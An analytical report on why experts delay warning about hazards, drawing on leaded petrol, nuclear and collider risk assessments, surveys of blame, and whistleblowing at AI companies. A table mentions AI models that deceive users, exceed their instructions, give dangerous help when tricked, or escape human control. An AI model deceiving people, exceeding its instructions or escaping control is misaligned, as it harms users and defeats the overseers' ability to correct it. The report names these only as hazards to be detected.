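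Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that year, read about the speech in a London newspaper. He had no laboratory and had done little work in nuclear physics, but he had read Wells's novel the year before. Szilard later recalled that the speech irritated him enough that he thought about it on walks through the city, and that within weeks the answer came to him while he was waiting at a traffic light. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932, has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the first reaction would cause two more, and those two would cause four. After 80 doublings, about 10²⁴ nuclei would react at once, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard saw that such a reaction could be used in a bomb as well as a power station, and he later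 campaigned to keep this kind of research secret.

Rutherford was right that the method physicists were using could not work, but he wrongly concluded that no method could. Knowing the existing method better than anyone else did not prevent this mistake. The first nuclear reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after his speech. A physicist who shared his view in 1933, however honest and brave, would have had no danger to report.

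People remember the "moonshine" remark because somebody built the bomb, so the story isn't evidence of how often experts make this mistake. If leading experts dismissed 100 proposed capabilities and five later turned out to be possible, all the famous anecdotes would come from those five, even though the experts were right 95% of the time.

Szilard was also far from certain. The elements he first thought promising, beryllium and indium, did not work, and in December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction. News that uranium nuclei could split arrived within weeks. Rutherford's private opinion may also have differed from his public one. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford quietly advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject. If so, the speech is a poor guide even to what Rutherford himself had noticed.

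AI researchers' worries are similarly linked to what they think is possible. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 4,260 of them about artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI as broadly capable as people. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or the difficulty of aligning AI with human values as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

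### Where the main AI hazards belong

AI hazards include all three kinds, and outsiders' chances of detecting them vary a lot.

| AI hazard | Kind | Who is placed to see it first | Can outsiders detect it unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released model gives dangerous help when users trick it | Device fault | Developer's testers, then users | Yes, by testing it |
| An unreleased model deceives its users or exceeds its instructions | Device fault | Developer's staff | No |
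| Chatbots worsen some users' mental health | Distant harm | Doctors and families | Partly |
| Companies hire fewer junior staff | Distant harm | Economists and job seekers | Yes, though the cause is hard to prove |
| An unreleased model can break into well-defended computers | New capability | Developer's staff | No |
| Future AI systems escape human control | Future capability | Anyone who takes the idea seriously | They can argue for it but not observe it |

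Device faults in a released AI model are easier for outsiders to find than the DC-10's weak cargo door was, because anyone with an account can test the model. Thousands of users will try things that its developers never thought of, much as users of climate models sometimes saw flaws that the modellers missed. Before release, the developer's staff have the same advantage over outsiders that the DC-10's engineers had.

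Not everyone who works for an AI company has this view. A salesperson, or an engineer who builds products on a model that another team trained, may know only the published test scores and be as confident as MacKenzie's missile users. Even the team that trained the model has to test it to discover much of what it can do, because nobody wrote its abilities line by line. Like the nanomaterial producers, the team may miss things it doesn't look for.

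Distant harms leave evidence in clinics, schools and employment statistics, where developers have no advantage over outsiders. Outsiders may still need the company's records to show that AI was the cause. A psychiatrist may notice that several patients with delusions had talked to a chatbot for hours a day, but only the company can count how many similar users came to no harm. Irving Selikoff avoided this problem in studying asbestos by using a trade union's records, but unions don't keep records of people's chatbot conversations.

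Outsiders can argue about future capabilities as well as insiders can, as long as the relevant science is public. Szilard, for example, relied only on a newspaper, a novel and some published physics. Once a company has trained a model with the capability, however, the best evidence is the company's internal test results. For six weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its staff were already using a model capable of hacking, and outsiders who had warned about AI hacking for years could not have known this.

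## How much evidence experts wait for before warning

An expert who notices a possible hazard usually has only a suspicion. They might put the chance of serious harm at 5%, and must decide whether that is enough to warn anyone outside the organisation. For society, the right threshold depends on how much harm a warning could do and how much it could prevent. Experts often have a personal interest in waiting until the probability is much higher.

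### Two warning thresholds

Suppose people respond to a warning with precautions that cost C, whether or not the hazard is real. If it is real, it will do harm H, and the precautions will avert a share r of that harm. If the probability that the hazard is real is p, the precautions save p × r × H on average. Society gains from the warning when this is more than C, which means when

p > C / (rH).

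If precautions cost 1 and would avert harm of 100, society's threshold for a warning is a 1% chance that the danger is real. The threshold stays at 1% even if people act on only half of all warnings, because that halves both the expected cost and the expected saving. But it rises as a product spreads and less harm can still be averted. If delay cuts the avertable harm from 100 to 10, the threshold rises to 10%, so an expert who waits for stronger evidence may end up needing more than was needed at first.

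Now suppose the expert loses L if the alarm proves false, gains G if it proves true, and neither gains nor loses by keeping quiet. Speaking pays on average when pG is more than (1 − p)L, or

p > L / (L + G).

If the penalty for a false alarm equals the reward for a correct warning, the expert waits until a hazard is 50% likely before warning, and so doesn't mention one that is 5% likely. Society would have gained 4 on average from hearing about that hazard (0.05 × 100 − 1), but the expert would have lost 0.9 of a penalty on average by speaking (0.95 − 0.05).

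If experts warned of 100 such hazards, the precautions would cost 100 and prevent harm worth 500, even though 95 of the alarms would be false. So people who warn when they should will often look like alarmists. The expert's threshold would fall to 1% only if the reward for a true alarm were 99 times the penalty for a false one.

Experts have even less reason to warn if precautions work, because a prevented disaster can look like one that was never going to happen. Suppose half of all true alarms look false for this reason. An expert who loses as much for an alarm that looks false as they gain for one that looks true would then break even on true alarms, on average, and lose on false ones, so they could never expect to gain by warning.

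This model is crude. Many experts care about the harm itself, which works like a larger reward, and some would be ashamed to have kept quiet. An expert can also say "there is a 5% chance", which isn't wrong if nothing happens. But listeners can only check such a statement against a long series of similar ones, and most experts raise an alarm once in a career, if ever. Researchers have measured how much experts fear blame in practice.

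### How scientific custom raises the bar

Scientists learn to avoid announcing effects that don't exist. They usually use a significance test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as striking as the one they observed. In many fields, researchers claim an effect only if that probability is below 5%. This limits false positives but not missed effects, which are common in small studies. For example, if a chemical doubles the rate of a disease from 1% to 2%, a study of 200 exposed workers will find about four cases instead of two, and chance often produces a difference of that size.

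If 1,000 suspected hazards each have a 5% chance of being real, about 50 are real and 950 are not. If researchers run a small study of each, with a 20% chance of detecting a real harm and a 5% chance of a false positive, they will get significant results for about 10 of the real hazards and 48 of the harmless ones. A significant result therefore raises the probability that a hazard is real to about 17%, which is still too low for the expert who waits for 50%. A non-significant result lowers it only from 5% to 4.2%, still four times society's threshold, even though a newspaper could truthfully report that the study had found no significant evidence of harm.

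In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), a paper on the safety of a particle collider, the physicist Adrian Kent considers even a one-in-a-million chance of error alarmingly high when scientists dismiss the idea that an experiment might destroy the Earth. He contrasts this with everyday research, where scientists often dismiss ideas that have at best a 1% chance of being right, which is a sensible way to spend research time.

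By custom, people who allege harm also usually have to prove it. A product that nobody has studied then counts as safe, and its makers have little reason to study it. Even in fields where engineers normally have to prove that a design is safe, managers under pressure can instead demand proof that it is unsafe, as they did the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986.

### Leaded petrol

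In the early 1920s General Motors wanted an additive to stop its new, more powerful engine from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. The company's chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead worked. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the additive became standard despite warnings in the 1920s from experts on lead. Herbert Needleman took a leading part in the later dispute, so this is partly one side's account, but *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review in a World Health Organization journal, reports the same.

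The first warning about leaded petrol came in 1922, three years before the date from which its lag of about 50 years is usually counted. William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor who knew of wartime research on tetraethyl lead as a weapon, told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked General Motors whether it had considered the danger. Midgley replied that the company had given it "very serious consideration", although it had no experimental data. He said the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

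General Motors then paid the government's Bureau of Mines to test the additive on animals. The companies required the bureau to write "ethyl" instead of "lead", even in internal letters, and to submit drafts for approval. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, refused to take part. He wanted an unbiased investigation, and no general sale until there was absolute proof that the public would be safe. Soon afterwards he lost his long-standing contract with the bureau and another with Standard Oil, a partner in the new Ethyl Corporation.

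In October 1924, five workers at Standard Oil's plant in New Jersey died within days, after hallucinations and paranoia, and another 35 had severe symptoms. At least six more had died at two other plants. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines reported that the animal tests showed no risk to the public. Critics, including David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, replied that the bureau had used too few animals for too short a time.

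The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in Washington in May 1925. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist, spoke first for the industry and argued that nobody had evidence of a risk to the public. Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, asked how anyone could control exposure across a whole country when workers got lead poisoning even in strictly run factories.

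Taken literally, Henderson's demand for absolute proof of safety sets the threshold at zero, which no product could meet. Kehoe's demand for proof of harm sets it near 100%. Edsall's position was closer to the formula, because he thought the hazard was clear enough that only long and careful study could justify continuing.

Some of the disagreement was about how much precaution would hold back progress, rather than how likely harm was. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, told the conference that leaded petrol was safe because 27 months of sales would have revealed any poisoning. A week earlier he had written privately that he agreed with a government scientist who wanted to stop the public using lead, but that human progress could not go on under such restrictions. Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. Whether money or a sincere belief in progress moved him, he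 assured the public that the petrol was safe when his real argument was that restrictions would hold back progress.

The cost of keeping lead out of petrol depended on the alternatives. In 1921 Midgley had driven a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30% alcohol, and told fellow engineers that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages", one of which was price. But by April 1925, when the companies had invested in lead, he and his superior Charles Kettering were claiming that science knew of no other material that would do the job. The Surgeon General had planned to discuss alternatives for two or three days, but the conference ended in less than seven hours without discussing them. If an available substitute would have done nearly as well, C was small, and even a modest probability of harm would have justified keeping lead out.

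The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a government committee investigated. In seven months the committee examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers and found no good grounds for a ban. But it cautioned that longer exposure might yet cause lead poisoning or chronic disease, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The Public Health Service let it lapse anyway, and for the next 40 years the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors paid for every study of the additive. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) likewise finds that the industry financed scientists willing to support it.

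Robert Kehoe demanded proof that leaded gasoline was harmful, but his standard was almost impossible to meet. He ran a laboratory in Cincinnati that Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors had funded, and *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes him as the industry's designated spokesman. Kehoe compared workers who handled the lead additive with others in the same factory who did not. He found lead in both groups and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. Critics had already pointed out in 1925 that the second group was breathing the same fumes. Kehoe eventually accepted this and looked for unexposed people in a remote farming village in Mexico. He found lead in the villagers' bodies, food and utensils, and took this as confirmation that some lead in the body was natural.

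Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, found the mistake. He had worked out the age of the Earth from lead isotopes, which required extreme precautions to keep stray lead out of his samples, and he wondered where that lead came from. Using Greenland ice, deep-sea tuna and ancient mummies, he and his colleagues estimated that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe's "unexposed" groups had therefore been exposed too, and comparing workers with them could have hidden almost any harm from ordinary levels of lead.

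When a journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's 1965 paper, Kehoe recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. By Patterson's account, visitors from Ethyl offered him research money in return for favourable results. After he refused, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and trustees of his own institute asked his department's chairman to fire him. An expert in Patterson's position faces a large L long before anyone can tell whether the warning is correct.

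Patterson had shown that people's exposure to lead was unnatural, but not what it did to them. In 1979 Needleman, using public money that had become available after 1970, published a study comparing the lead in children's milk teeth with their intelligence and behaviour. Children with more lead had lower IQ scores. Needleman and Gee put the loss at about 5 points, which the industry called small. In a population with an average IQ of 100 and the usual spread, a 5-point loss for everyone raises the share of people below 70 from 2.3% to 4.8% and lowers the share above 130 from 2.3% to 1%.

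By then the phase-out had begun. General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit its cars with catalytic converters, which are ruined by lead, and in 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered reductions in the lead in petrol to protect health. Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing that there was no proof that lead in the air had poisoned anyone. An appeal court upheld the rules in 1976, ruling that the law allowed regulators to act before harm occurred. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average level in Americans' blood fell by 37%. The government did eventually act without full proof, but it took a change in the law and a manufacturer with its own reason to want lead removed from petrol.

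### Igniting the atmosphere

Nearly all the Manhattan Project physicists thought a bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but they investigated the danger anyway. The explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would set off the surrounding air. Emil Konopinski and colleagues compared the energy these reactions would release with the energy hot air loses as radiation. In a 1946 report, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they concluded that the losses always exceed the gains, so the reaction would die out. Konopinski had done the analysis before the first test in July 1945. Enrico Fermi still took joking bets in the final hours on whether the test would destroy the world, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test.

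Arthur Compton, who led the project's laboratory in Chicago, is the only one of them known to have said how much risk he would accept. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. AI Impacts calculates that this limit amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, given the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945.

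Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, rejected the figure. In 1976 he wrote that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probabilities. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he also wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 Bethe gave a different explanation, telling Adrian Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent agrees that nothing in Konopinski's report could have produced such a number. But Compton lived for three years after Buck's article and apparently never corrected it, so Kent infers that he probably did give Buck the figure. If so, the calculated risk was worthless, but Compton may still have been sincere about the limit.

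Compton's limit was for stopping the project, and nobody offered the public a say before the test. People did worry afterwards, and by March 1946 Bethe was answering "much public discussion" of the risk in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Bethe, 1946). That is much earlier than the date AI Impacts suggests for public knowledge of it. Bethe explained that a bomb heats the surrounding air to around a million degrees, while the centres of ordinary stars reach 20 million, and even there the relevant reactions take millions of years. He concluded that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins", but thought a new calculation essential before anyone tested an improved one.

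Physicists could investigate on so little evidence because a calculation takes little effort and did not commit them to stopping anything. Biologists went further in 1974, when they asked colleagues to pause some gene-splicing experiments that they themselves thought were probably harmless.

### The 1999 collider reports

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned in a letter to Scientific American that it might in theory create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter made partly of strange quarks. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it could attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, growing until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but a surge of media inquiries followed, according to the legal study *Agencies and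 Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. A second group, at CERN, the European laboratory that was planning similar experiments, wrote its own paper.

Both groups had theoretical reasons to think a dangerous strangelet impossible or nearly so. They also argued from the fact that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, estimates that, on its most favourable assumptions, the Moon has survived the equivalent of 10²² relevant collisions. The chance that any one such collision is dangerous is therefore probably no more than about 1 in 10²². RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, and multiplying the two numbers gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on the chance of catastrophe.

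The limit depends heavily on which natural collisions count as similar to RHIC's. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) used stars instead of the Moon. They reasoned that strangelets formed in space would end up in stars and destroy them, so astronomers would see more explosions than they do. The table gives the limits for ten years of running and the average number of deaths each would imply for a population of six billion.

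| Evidence, and the collisions that count | Upper limit on the chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron on iron, at lower energies than RHIC's | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars: heavy nuclei, at RHIC's energy | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon: gold on iron, at lower energies | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
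| Moon: gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | – |

Dar and colleagues called their result "a safe and stringent upper bound" and wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent points out that this misreads the calculation. If the true risk were at their limit, the collider would produce an average of one dangerous strangelet in 500 million years, so a run of that length would probably destroy the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven report made a similar mistake when it said that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

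After Kent complained, the Brookhaven group withdrew the phrase, improved its limits by a factor of ten and wrote that it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understands it, the government had approved the experiment partly on the basis of the first version. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

The true risk can be far below an upper limit, and Kent accepts that it may well be zero. Jaffe and colleagues replied that their case had always rested on theory, and that anyone can get around an empirical limit by assuming strange enough physics. Even if dangerous strangelets exist, one production model that they consider generous puts the chance of making a typical one at RHIC at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. That is a strong defence of the experiment, but it doesn't support the claim that the evidence from the Moon and stars was reassurance enough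 by itself.

Kent then worked out a limit consistent with other safety rules. British guidelines for nuclear waste capped the risk of killing about five people at one in a million per year. Killing six billion is about a billion times worse, so the matching limit is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. The limit falls to about 10⁻²² per year if future people count too, assuming that ten billion people are alive at any one time for the next billion years and each lives 100 years, so that extinction would eliminate 10¹⁷ lives. The same reasoning underlies society's warning threshold, where the acceptable probability shrinks in proportion as H grows.

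Álvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN authors, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of disaster by the world's population. But Kent asks whether anyone would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and it is hard to see why a gamble with the same expected deaths should be more acceptable. Others proposed comparing the risk with the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity, roughly 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replies that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one.

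A better objection is that the calculation leaves out the benefits of research, including the small chance of a discovery that saves many lives. Kent concedes that these benefits might justify a looser limit on risk, but not calling the risk negligible. Also, a safety argument with even a one-in-a-million chance of containing a serious mistake cannot by itself establish that a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵. Independent arguments help, but the limits derived from the Moon and stars rely on some of the same physics as the theoretical argument.

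Kent proposed agreeing on acceptable risk limits well before any risky experiment, and involving experts with no stake in it. RHIC began operating in 2000, and no catastrophe followed. That doesn't settle the dispute, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived even if the risk had been 1 in 100,000.

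## What speaking up costs the expert

An expert who expects to lose more from a false alarm than to gain from a true one will keep quiet about most unlikely hazards. Some researchers have studied how much people fear that loss by asking them what they would do in a hypothetical case. Others have traced what happened to people who spoke up.

### Imagined warnings

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 American adults imagined that they were experts on biological risks and saw a 5% chance of a new virus that would kill millions of people. They could warn society and recommend a $10 billion vaccine programme, which would prevent all the harm but be wasted if the virus never came. Even if the virus killed only one million people, the programme would save 50,000 lives on average, at $200,000 each, far less than the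 cost per life that American regulators routinely accept.

Half the participants learned that their names would be public, and half that they would stay anonymous. Both groups read that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, the likelihood of warning averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group. Fear of blame discouraged some people, but the named group's average likelihood of warning was still above the middle of the scale.

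Three further studies compared an unlikely but severe risk with a likely but smaller one.

| Participants | What they rated | Unlikely, severe risk | Likely, smaller risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 539 American adults | Willingness to pay a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| The same adults | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| 498 elected local officials in the US | Preference for signing a newspaper article, out of 5 | 3.87 | 4.14 |
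| 500 machine-learning researchers | Worry about criticism for warning | 3.56 | 2.96 |

Some of the American adults read about a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and the rest read about one with a 99% chance of killing 1 million. The expected deaths are almost equal (1,000,000 and 990,000), so society has about as much reason to want one warning as the other. The officials considered a 1% chance of losing $100 million in local revenue or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. In a repeat of the storm study, 381 Chinese participants were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever risk they read about.

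The machine-learning researchers, who had all published at leading conferences, imagined warning the government and the public about AI risks over the next five years. When they compared two risks that were equally important to prepare for, they worried more about warning of the unlikely one. This fits the general pattern, but probability may not be the only reason. Severe AI risks also sound more like science fiction than risks such as job losses do, and a researcher might expect ridicule for raising them even if they were likely.

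People were much more willing to warn when others had already done so, which makes the first person to speak unusually important. Suppose one expert in a group of ten would speak alone, another would speak after one colleague had, another after two, and so on. All ten end up warning. If the boldest one changes jobs, none of the other nine speaks, even though they are as willing as before. Caviola and colleagues found cascades of this kind in a simulation.

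The fear of blame is partly justified. Participants judged a warning to be less justifiable if the danger never materialised, even though the warner had the same information when deciding. A sample of judges and lawyers, who may have to rule on whether an expert acted reasonably, did the same. Participants were more willing to warn when there was objective evidence, such as an asteroid that anyone could see. They also blamed a mistaken warner less, and trusted them more, if the warner had said at the time that the danger was unlikely.

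Some experts may worry less about their own reputation than about their cause. A post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet suggests that people who see real risks from AI may be scared to mention them because a false alarm could discredit later warnings. The post rejects the underlying assumption that people should get only one chance to raise an alarm.

All these choices were hypothetical, so nobody gave up a quarter of their income, and people may be braver on a questionnaire than in front of a manager. Participants were also told that decision-makers would listen to anonymous warnings, which is an optimistic assumption because an outsider can't easily check an anonymous expert's qualifications. The results are good evidence that blame matters, and that it matters more for unlikely risks, but they can't show how many real warnings blame prevents.

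### What happened to people who spoke

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Many of the results are ranges because some cases were unclear. Unclear cases are counted as "no" in the lower figure and "yes" in the upper.

In a sample of 30 cases, employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers. Between 20% and 30% unjustly lost their jobs, and at least 13% received death threats. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43–57%, helped those of 17–30% and made little difference to the rest. Even if the sample were representative, it is so small that the true rate of retaliation could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

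At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seem to have had moral motives, at least 33% also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case rather than rely on the whistleblowers' own flattering explanations. But we can infer little about employees in general from the share with moral motives, because someone who cared only about pay and promotion would usually have kept quiet and so would not be on any list of whistleblowers.

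At least 43% of the whistleblowers had feared retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report, a doubt that would remain even if speaking up were safe.

At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% of the last reports went outside, so many whistleblowers tried their employer first and warned outsiders only later. Most of the wrongdoing was ongoing, typically for about three years, so there was still harm to prevent after a delay of some months.

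Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people whose reports eventually succeeded, and that it favours famous cases. Only 13% sought anonymity, probably because an anonymous source makes a poorer news story. This focus on famous cases could also exaggerate the retaliation, since a scientist who received death threats is more newsworthy than one whose manager fixed the problem.

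Studies of fraud have larger samples. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 17% of the large corporate frauds revealed by someone other than the company's management, more than any other group. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Checking accounts is part of an auditor's job, yet half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% of those whose client's fraud was exposed by someone else.

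Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) point out in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that the 82% comes from only 17 people. They tracked up to 1,168 people who had sued companies for defrauding the American government. More than a third of the employees said the company had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. But in the long run their incomes were just 8.6% lower than those of similar colleagues, or about $6,500 a year, and the researchers found no lasting damage to their social lives.

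That estimate of lost income is probably too low. Dey and colleagues could not see anyone's pay, so they used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. Someone who lost half their salary but kept their house would show no loss. Some drug-company employees who spoke up also had health problems. In *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, 13 of the 26 people interviewed reported stress-related problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

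All these figures describe people who chose to speak up. As Dyck and colleagues note, these people presumably expected to gain more than they lost. Those who kept quiet may have had more to lose, so the average person who sees a hazard would probably lose more by speaking up than the records suggest.

### How much a reward changes

Under the US False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. This makes rewards much more likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries.

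The reward may not explain the whole difference. Health-care fraud often consists of false bills, which a clerk can recognise, whereas a clerk at a bank may never see the accounts that would reveal fraud. Dey and colleagues had a better test, because appeal courts in some parts of the United States made rewards more generous while the rules elsewhere stayed the same. The affected courts then received 6.9% more lawsuits. The government spent longer investigating them and companies settled slightly more of them, so the extra lawsuits were apparently not just baseless claims. The study measured the effect of raising an existing reward, and introducing one where there was none could have a larger effect.

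The average person who sues under the Act can expect about $140,000, which would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years. The Act offers nothing to an engineer who warns about a dangerous product if no one has defrauded the government.

### When employment changes the expert's judgement

An expert's job can affect what they believe about a danger, as well as whether they mention a danger they privately believe in.

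*Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology. One question was whether a study showing that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in people. Toxicologists in industry were less than half as likely to agree as those in universities or government. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) repeated the question in Canada, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) repeated it in Britain. The table also includes responses to a more general statement about animal tests.

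| Statement and country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in animals means cancer in people: US | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| The same: Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| The same: Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |
| Animals' reactions reliably predict people's: Canada | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| The same: Britain | 52% | 37% | 50% |

In Britain, the industry toxicologists trusted animal tests more than academics did. But when a test found cancer, their agreement fell by 22 percentage points, while the academics' rose slightly. One would expect this if people look harder for flaws in evidence that is bad for their employer.

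It could also come from knowing the tests well. Cancer studies give animals very high doses, and 85.5% of all the British toxicologists agreed that this can make the studies overestimate the risk to people. The toxicologists in industry had more experience of testing. Agreement also fell, by 15 points, among British government toxicologists, who had no product to sell. None of the surveys shows which group was right.

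The gap between industry and universities was also smaller in Canada (16 points) and Britain (10 points) than in the United States (27 points). About 115 industry toxicologists and 80 academics replied in Britain, and a 10-point gap on one question could easily arise by chance in groups of that size. Women rated most risks higher than men did, and they made up 38% of the British academics but 23% of the industry toxicologists. If women were 20 points more likely than men to agree with the statement about cancer, this would explain 3 of the 10 points. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the effect of affiliation was real but that they couldn't separate its causes.

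Self-selection is the most obvious explanation other than pressure. Someone who thinks most industrial chemicals are dangerous is unlikely to apply to a chemical company. If everyone chose their employer this way and never changed their mind, the survey results would be much the same.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign experts to employers at random. One experiment with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists came close. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, researchers paid 108 of them to score the same sex offenders' files for the risk of reoffending. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to a side, so some believed that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those on the prosecution side tended to give higher scores. Two experts' scores on these scales usually differ by no more than a few points,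 but opposing experts often differed by more than the normal error, according to UVA Health. Not all of the experts showed the bias.

A single paid assignment was therefore enough to change some experts' judgement, and self-selection cannot explain that result. This doesn't show that pressure explains most of the gap among toxicologists. A court case has two declared sides, which may encourage partisanship more than laboratory work does. But a toxicologist may work for the same company for 20 years, which could create more pressure than a single assignment.

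Protecting employees of AI companies will produce more warnings if they privately believe in a danger and fear the penalty for speaking up, but it will change little if the company has attracted people who don't believe in the danger or has gradually persuaded its employees to dismiss it. Departures can also reduce the share of employees who are worried, without anyone changing their mind. If 30 of a company's 100 researchers are seriously worried and half of those 30 resign, as several AI researchers did in 2026, the worried share falls from 30% to 18%.

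### Shares and silence at AI companies

AI researchers often have much more to lose than the whistleblowers in the fraud studies. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. They also describe the industry as tight-knit, so a researcher who angers one employer may lose friends and future colleagues as well as a job.

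Much of the experts' pay comes as equity, meaning shares or similar rights whose value depends on the company's. Experts can usually hope to gain from a warning that proves correct, but those with equity can lose money from it, and they lose more the more seriously people take the warning. If a warning delays a product and reduces the company's value by 5%, an employee with $2 million in equity loses $100,000, whether or not the hazard is real.

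In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also prohibited signatories from saying that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, had refused to sign and believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

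Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements and removed the clause from its exit papers. Nobody is known to have lost equity, but the threat of losing it can still keep people silent.

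The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June. Its signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

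Current employees seem more reluctant than former ones to put their names to a warning. Four of the five current employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, compared with two of the eight former employees. These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with Caviola and colleagues' finding that people are more willing to warn anonymously. Each signatory also had twelve others to share the blame.

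Some of the pressure has eased since then. In 2024, OpenAI changed its rules so that former employees could take part in its share sales on the same terms as current ones. This mattered because a private company can decide who may sell its shares and when, and people cannot spend equity they are not allowed to sell. California's SB 53 now protects some staff who report catastrophic risks. But ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply, and a researcher may not know whether a particular test result counts as a trade secret.

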